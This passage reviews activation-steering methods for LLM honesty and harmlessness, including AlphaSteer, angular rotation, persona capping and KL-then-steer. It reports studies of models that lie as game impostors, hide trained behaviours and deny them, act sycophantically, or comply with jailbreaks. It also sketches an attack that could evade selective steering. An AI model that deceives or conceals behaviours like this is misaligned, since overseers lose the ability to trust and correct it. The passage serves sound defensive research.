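In the game Among Us, language models playing impostors lie to the other players to avoid discovery. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors toward honesty, the other players' win rate rose from about 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The researchers argue that the impostors lost because they became honest, not because they played worse, since these methods don't measurably reduce capability. That claim is reasonable only for the mirror method. The target method had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the difference between 80% and 95% may come from worse play.

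A loss of capability matters less in an audit, where nobody relies on the model for useful work. AuditBench contains models trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it, and an investigating agent has to identify the behaviour. With either selective method as a tool, the agent found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The benchmark's own honesty-steering tool did no better than no steering. The tool with selective steering also used a vector from different contrast data, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the selective methods.

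The same honesty vector still worked after the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on risky financial data. The fine-tuning lowered MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% (target) and 74.6% (mirror). The fine-tuning also made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 40.7% of the time, which steering reduced only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

Selective steering also creates a new target for attackers, because a prompt that keeps the activations on the honest side of the boundary while the model deceives the user would avoid steering. These experiments don't test such an attack.

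### Steering only flagged prompts

A classifier can instead use the whole prompt to determine whether to steer the response. It could distinguish a disguised harmful request from a harmless one that the model is equally inclined to refuse, which no fixed refusal vector can do.

Stickland and colleagues tested two classifiers with their harmlessness vector on Llama-2-7b-chat. The first was a probe on the model's own activations at layer 20 of 32, which adds almost no computation. Probes at lower layers would have let steering start earlier but didn't perform well. The second was Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model with about 8 billion parameters, which roughly doubles the memory required.

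| | Probe | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench requests wrongly flagged | 20% | 0% |
| Prompts in the attack test flagged | 67% | 70% |
| MT-Bench score, steering flagged prompts only | 6.43 | 6.53 |
| Attacks that succeed, steering flagged prompts only | 19.6% | 20.0% |

Steering every prompt at the same strength lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 6.05 and the attack success rate from 20.3% to 19.3%. The probe recovered about 80% of the lost MT-Bench score, as expected if it steered only 20% of requests. Llama Guard 2 recovered all of the lost score.

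Both classifiers left about 30% of the attack test unflagged, and the model answered those prompts without steering. Not all of these were classifier errors, since some prompts were ambiguous, such as requests for fiction about a crime. With Llama Guard 2, steering reduced the attack success rate by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 when it applied to every prompt. Differences this small could be due to chance.

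MT-Bench is also an easy test of false alarms, because few of its questions sound dangerous. A classifier that flags none of them might still flag a question about killing a Python process.

False alarms can do much more damage than the probe's did. Sheng and colleagues tested a conditional method that adds a refusal vector when a prompt's activations are similar enough to those of known harmful prompts. On all three of their models, accuracy on both sets of maths problems fell to zero. They think the method misclassified maths problems as harmful requests. The models still answered 76% to 94% of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so testing only for over-refusal would not have revealed the problem. The researchers were comparing this method with their own, and a better similarity threshold might have prevented the failure.

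### Leaving harmless activations unchanged

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, replaces the yes-or-no decision with a matrix Δ that calculates a different edit for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

λ is the steering strength, and Δ is chosen so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones.

To do this, they record activations from many harmless prompts and find the null space, which is the set of directions in which those activations have almost no component. A projection matrix P removes everything outside the null space, and a second matrix turns what remains into an edit. They fit the second matrix by least squares so that activations from harmful prompts produce the edit r, with a penalty on large values to prevent overfitting.

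Suppose all the harmless activations look like (3, 0) or (5, 0), and a typical harmful one is (4, 2). The null space is the second coordinate, so P turns (4, 2) into (0, 2), which the second matrix turns into r. A new harmless activation of (6, 0) stays unchanged. But an unusual harmless one at (4, 1) gets half of r, and a disguised harmful one at (4, 0.2) gets only a tenth. The guarantee therefore covers only prompts that resemble the harmless sample. Even for those it's approximate, because real activations rarely have a component of exactly zero in any direction, and the method treats the smallest components as zero.

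The table compares AlphaSteer with no steering and with the conditional method, in percent.

| Model | Method | Attacks blocked | XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48 | 92 | 50 | 81 |
| | Conditional | 81 | 90 | 31 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 92 | 91 | 48 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21 | 97 | 50 | 96 |
| | Conditional | 67 | 94 | 27 | 0 |
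| | AlphaSteer | 97 | 96 | 48 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 25 | 82 | 50 | 79 |
| | Conditional | 73 | 76 | 25 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98 | 79 | 49 | 79 |

AlphaSteer has the best results for harmlessness steering covered here. It blocked nearly as many attacks as the plain refusal vector and hardly changed the models' usefulness, whereas the plain vector made the same models almost useless. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it blocked 63% of attacks that used requests written in cipher. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that its effectiveness on larger models and on reasoning models is unknown.

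AlphaSteer did less well in a later comparison. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a rival method that gives each token its own steering strength. Over a range of strengths, this method had a better trade-off with MMLU accuracy than AlphaSteer on three models, and AlphaSteer's losses were largest on Qwen 2.5 7B. In both papers, the researchers ran their competitors' methods themselves and may have tuned their own more carefully. An independent test on new attacks and new kinds of harmless prompt would be more convincing than either paper's results.

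### Rotating activations

Adding a large vector can overwhelm the information already in an activation, which is why very strong steering makes a model's output stray from the prompt. Rotating the activation instead avoids this by changing only two of its dimensions and preserving its length.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, first compute a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts at each layer. They take the direction that is most similar to the others as one axis of a plane, b₁. The second axis, b₂, comes from the direction in which the layers' vectors vary most. If q is the part of an activation that lies in this plane, the edit is

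h′ = h − q + ‖q‖ × (cos θ × b₁ + sin θ × b₂)

Users adjust the angle θ instead of α. An angle near zero points toward refusal, and the opposite side of the circle points toward compliance.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, (3, 4, 10), and the first two lie in the plane. The part in the plane has length 5, so rotating to θ = 0 gives (5, 0, 10). The activation's length is 11.2 before and after, and the third number makes up the same share of it. Adding 20 to the first number instead gives (23, 4, 10), with a length of 25.4. After the next layer normalises that activation, the third number is less than half what it would have been without steering. Rotation avoids this at any angle, but it can't push the first number above 5, so it may be too weak when the part in the plane is small.

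An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point toward the harmful side of b₁. Vu and Nguyen applied it before every attention and feedforward step in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each model at 10-degree intervals around the circle on shortened versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

For most models, accuracy stayed close to normal at all steering angles. The clear exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse on every benchmark between 160° and 280°. The larger Qwen2.5-7B complied with a harmful request when steered to 200° and refused at 20°. If the angles have similar effects in the smaller model, most of the damage was at angles that a safety team wouldn't use.

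Some models scored higher with steering than without it, but each shortened benchmark has only 100 questions. A score of 70% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points, so these gains are probably due to chance. Moderate losses could also go unnoticed.

Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models wrote incoherent text over much of the circle. Refusal phrases appeared in the wrong language, mainly Chinese for Qwen, although the prompts were in English. Vu and Nguyen suggest that several features share the plane in small models, so rotating one disturbs the others. With the adaptive rule, perplexity stayed closer to that of unsteered text. Coherence in these small models therefore depended on which activations were rotated, as well as on preserving their length.

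The main experiments measure refusal of harmful requests and accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, but not refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, where refusal steering has often done the most harm.

### Capping activations along a direction

Another approach is to intervene only when an activation leaves its normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the persona a chat model adopts. The researchers had models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded the average activation for each. The assistant axis is the model's average activation when it behaves normally minus the average over the characters it fully played.

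Models tended to drift away from the assistant end of this axis when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model about its own consciousness. Coding questions and requests for practical instructions kept them near that end. The further a model was from the assistant end, the more often it complied with a harmful request on the next turn (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). The demon persona gave more harmful responses than the angel persona although both were about equally far from the assistant end, so distance alone didn't determine harm.

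Activation capping sets a minimum position τ on the axis:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, an activation at 8 stays where it is and an activation at 3 moves up to 5. An activation just below τ gets only a small edit, so one at 4.9 moves by 0.1. In Herbster and colleagues' target method, by contrast, the size of the edit jumps suddenly at the boundary.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their recordings, which was close to the average for normal assistant responses, so capping probably shifts many ordinary responses slightly too. Capping one layer wasn't enough, so they capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen in Llama 3.3 70B. These layers were 70% to 89% of the way through the models, much deeper than the best layers for adding honesty vectors to Llama.

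Capping lowered the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 attacks that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. It did not reduce overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

Capping also helped in long conversations that involved no attack. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and said they wanted to leave the world behind, and the unsteered model endorsed the idea. With capping, the model identified the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. A fixed refusal vector would work poorly here because the model should help the user rather than refuse.

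The results may be somewhat optimistic because Lu and colleagues compared many combinations of layers and thresholds by their harmful response rates and total benchmark scores, then reported the best. A gain on one benchmark can also hide a loss on another in the total. About 40% of the original harmful responses remained. The attacks all involved personas, so capping may be less effective against other kinds of attack.

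Capping would probably make creative writing worse too. Requests for a particular authorial voice also moved models away from the assistant end, so capping would act on many harmless stories, and none of the four benchmarks tests fiction. Capping keeps a model close to its normal persona rather than targeting honesty, so it can't correct dishonesty that is part of that persona.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

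If damage comes partly from activations that the later layers never saw in training, a developer can train the model on such activations. Stickland and colleagues call their version KL-then-steer. They add random steering vectors to a model while it processes ordinary requests, and train it to give the same next-token probabilities as the original, unsteered model. The training minimises

average over v of KL(steered model's probabilities ‖ original model's probabilities)

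where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the earlier example of "The meeting was", steering toward joy at α = 1 gives a divergence of 0.19, which training would try to bring to zero.

The steering vectors used in training are differences between the model's activations on sentences about bad concepts, such as crime or anger, and on sentences about harmless ones, such as tennis. Their strength and sign vary at random, and one batch in eight has no steering so that the model also works normally without it. Training Llama-2-7b-chat this way took about 12 hours on one GPU.

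The model learned to ignore steering mainly on ordinary requests. Steering still affected its responses to attacks, which look different from the training requests.

Each cell in the table gives the result for the original model, then for the trained one.

| Strength | MT-Bench | Ordinary attacks that succeed | Stronger attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 → 6.63 | 20.3% → 20.4% | 92% → 90% |
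| −0.5 | 6.05 → 6.43 | 19.3% → 17.7% | 86% → 88% |
| −0.75 | 4.67 → 5.17 | 17.6% → 17.6% | 74% → 74% |

At the strongest setting, both models resisted attacks equally well, but the trained model scored 5.17 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.67 for the model without that training. The original model without steering scored 1.36 points higher than the trained model, so training recovered only about a quarter of the loss caused by steering.

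The moderate setting is more promising. At −0.5, the trained model resisted ordinary attacks about as well as the original model did at −0.75, and it scored only 0.10 lower on MT-Bench than the unsteered original. However, it gave almost no protection against the stronger attack. Fine-tuning on refusals reached the same MT-Bench score, blocked more attacks, and took far less training.

The paper's headline result is larger than its tables support. According to the abstract, the best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks while keeping the model almost as helpful as the original, but none of the settings in the results tables gives 44%. The main combination of KL-then-steer, fine-tuning and weak steering lowered ordinary attack success from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of about 33%. A variant with a much smaller fine-tuning update lowered it to 10.6%, a reduction of 48%, but its MT-Bench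 score fell to 6.10.

In an experiment more closely related to honesty, Stickland and colleagues also steered the same trained model against sycophancy, defined here as choosing a wrong answer because the user suggested it. They used a version of TruthfulQA that adds a randomly chosen user suggestion to each question.

| Model | Strength | Chose the user's answer | Chose the correct answer | MT-Bench |
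|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 71% | 28% | 6.53 |
| Original | −1 | 41% | 37% | 6.45 |
| Original | −1.5 | 28% | 33% | 6.13 |
| Trained | 0 | 68% | 28% | 6.63 |
| Trained | −1 | 35% | 41% | 6.61 |
| Trained | −1.5 | 22% | 39% | 6.24 |

At −1, the trained model was less sycophantic and more accurate than the original, and it scored slightly higher on MT-Bench than the unsteered original. Its training had not targeted sycophancy, so its tolerance of steering carried over to a new kind of vector.

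Stronger steering further reduced sycophancy but also began to reduce accuracy. The extreme case combined a system prompt against sycophancy with a steering strength of −1.5 on the original model. The model then chose the user's answer only 9% of the time and the correct one 23% of the time, so at least two-thirds of its answers were neither. This setting would rank best on sycophancy alone, even though the model was avoiding the user's suggestion without getting better at finding the correct answer.

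KL-then-steer depends on a difference between ordinary requests and those that need steering. That difference is clear for many attacks, but everyday dishonesty can occur in conversations that look like the training data. Training could then remove the benefit of steering along with its cost. The sycophancy result suggests that this doesn't always happen, but it comes from multiple-choice questions, which don't look much like everyday conversation.

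### Steering during training

Developers can also limit steering to training. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as sycophancy, and proposed using them for preventative steering. Lu and colleagues build on these vectors.

A company that has to fine-tune a model on data that would also make it more malicious can add a vector for evil to the model's activations during training. The vector supplies some of the malice in the data, so the weights don't have to change as much in that direction to fit it. The company removes the vector after training, and the resulting model is less malicious than it would have been without the vector. The model then runs without steering, so no edit disturbs its activations while it writes. Any damage from the method is already in the weights, and standard tests can measure it.

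Chen and colleagues reported that preventative steering caused almost no loss on MMLU. According to one reader of their charts, however, a coefficient of 1 in the evil experiment lowered the evil score from about 90 to about 50 and MMLU accuracy from about 58% to about 50%. If that reading is right, the model lost about a quarter of its margin over guessing and was still often malicious. These are approximate values for one trait at one strength, so the loss may be smaller for other traits or strengths, but 8 points is too large to call negligible.
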